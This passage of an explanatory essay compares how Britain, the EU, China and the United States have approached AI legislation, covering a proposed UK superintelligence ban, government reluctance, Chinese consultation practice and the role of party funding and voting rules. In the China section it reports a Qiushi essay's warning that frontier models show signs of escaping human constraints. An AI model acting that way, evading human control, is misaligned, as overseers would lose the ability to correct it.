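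On September 8 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could help someone build it. ControlAI drafted the text, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). More than 70 members of the two houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government refused. The Commons scheduled the bill's first full debate for November 13, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the help of the government, which controls most debating time.

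Pressure then came from inside Parliament. On November 18, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model or stop its release. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

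Burnham answered on November 30 with four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and AI that serves the public good. He did not announce a frontier AI bill. He told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he says his intervention came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders and from the AI Security Institute, so he was describing advice from experts rather than pressure from voters.

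In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained why the government was holding back from passing an AI law. The leading developers are in the United States and China, he said, and Britain might lose access to their models if it passed one. He said a country with "no one to regulate" is as badly off as one with all the companies and no rules (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports the interview). His fear has some basis, since the Trump administration had earlier stopped testers outside the United States from examining new American models, and the AI Security Institute had only recently resumed its tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American developers have stayed in the EU despite its regulations. Most of the large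 ones have signed its code of practice, although Meta refused. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a threat to withdraw is more believable in Britain.

Ministers can decline to act on polls like these when opponents are more likely than supporters to change their vote over the issue. Suppose 80% of voters want a law on frontier developers and 10% oppose it. If one supporter in a hundred would change their vote over it, passing the law gains the government 0.8% of the electorate. If one opponent in ten would do so, because they work in the industry or have money in it, the law loses the government 1%. A party that counted only votes would do nothing, despite support of eight to one. An organised sponsor can change that by making supporters care more or by punishing ministers who delay, as Britain's creative industries did on copyright. ControlAI has written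 a bill and recruited dozens of parliamentarians, but it hasn't yet made inaction politically damaging.

### What can be known about China

China has no competitive national elections, so the Communist Party can't lose office by ignoring opinion on AI. It still watches opinion closely, because anger that spreads can turn into unrest. Officials monitor social media, receive petitions and publish many draft rules for comment. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. Counties replied considerably more often when the writer threatened collective action or a complaint to higher officials, but claiming to be a loyal party member made no difference.

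Public anger about delivery apps may also have influenced regulation in China. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the apps' algorithms set deadlines so tight that riders broke traffic laws to meet them, and the article spread widely. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. The government was reining in large technology companies at the time, so the anger may have shaped one clause of a rule that was coming anyway.

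Consultation can also help the companies. China's April 2023 draft rules on generative AI made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. After a month of comments, the final version required them only to take effective steps to improve it.

On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, an essay from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

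The essay is good evidence that influential people in the party take loss of control seriously, or at least that the party is willing to let the idea be discussed. It isn't evidence that the Chinese public asked for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's Chinese respondents showed little preference for safety over innovation, so leaders following public opinion would have had little reason to emphasize catastrophic risks. But people in China may give pollsters the answers they think are politically safe.

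Even a close match between public opinion and policy in China would be hard to interpret. Leaders might have responded to the public or reached the same view independently, or state media might have shaped the public's view first. An AI safety law could also help the party control information or strengthen its position in talks with Washington. Researchers studying a Chinese AI law can't compare politicians who face a close election with those who don't, or read lobbying records, as they can in a democracy.

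### Which differences matter most?

Four political systems that differ in so many ways can't settle this, so any ranking is a judgement.

| | United States | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a national or EU-wide law | Any member of Congress | The Commission | In practice, the government | The party leadership |
| Developers at home | Most of the leaders | A few, such as Mistral | Google DeepMind, which is American-owned | Several, such as DeepSeek |
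| Main route for industry money | Election spending and lobbying | Lobbying | Lobbying | No competitive elections to fund |
| Binding duties on model developers | In state law only | Yes | No | Rules for AI services offered to the public |

Who can start legislation probably matters most. Opinion in Britain and the larger EU countries was similar, but MEPs could amend the AI Act, while British MPs had no equivalent bill. The Commission had proposed the Act in 2021 for other reasons, and the European Parliament could then add duties the Commission hadn't proposed. A British government with a majority can pass almost any law it wants, since it faces no 60-vote rule or presidential veto. But companies that dislike a bill need only persuade ministers to leave it out of the legislative programme. The closest British equivalent to the opportunity MEPs had is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill,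 now before the House of Lords, which ministers have said they may use to cover some AI incidents. In October, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute complained that these plans placed "no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

The location of the industry also matters. France and Germany resisted rules on AI models once each had a developer it hoped would become a national champion. This can't be the whole explanation, because Italy took the same side without a comparable company. Having few developers at home doesn't necessarily lead to strict rules, since British ministers treat it as a reason not to legislate. Having few seems to make strict rules more likely only when the market is too large for foreign companies to abandon.

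Party funding matters less in France and Britain than in the United States. France has banned corporate donations to parties since 1995, and Britain limits each party's spending to roughly £35 million in a general election, far less than the two American AI networks spent in 2026. Such rules make it harder for an industry to threaten a legislator the way Leading the Future threatened Alex Bores, but they did not stop Mistral's lobbyist from reaching his former colleagues in government.

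The effect of election rules is the least clear. Proportional voting gives seats in the European Parliament to smaller parties, such as the Greens, whose voters may care more about a subject than most people do. Britain's system gave Labour 63% of the seats in 2024 with 34% of the vote, so it doesn't need smaller parties to pass a bill. The influence of smaller parties might explain why the European Parliament was the strictest of the EU's institutions. But Germany also elects its parliament proportionally, and the Greens held the economy ministry when Germany opposed binding rules for foundation models.
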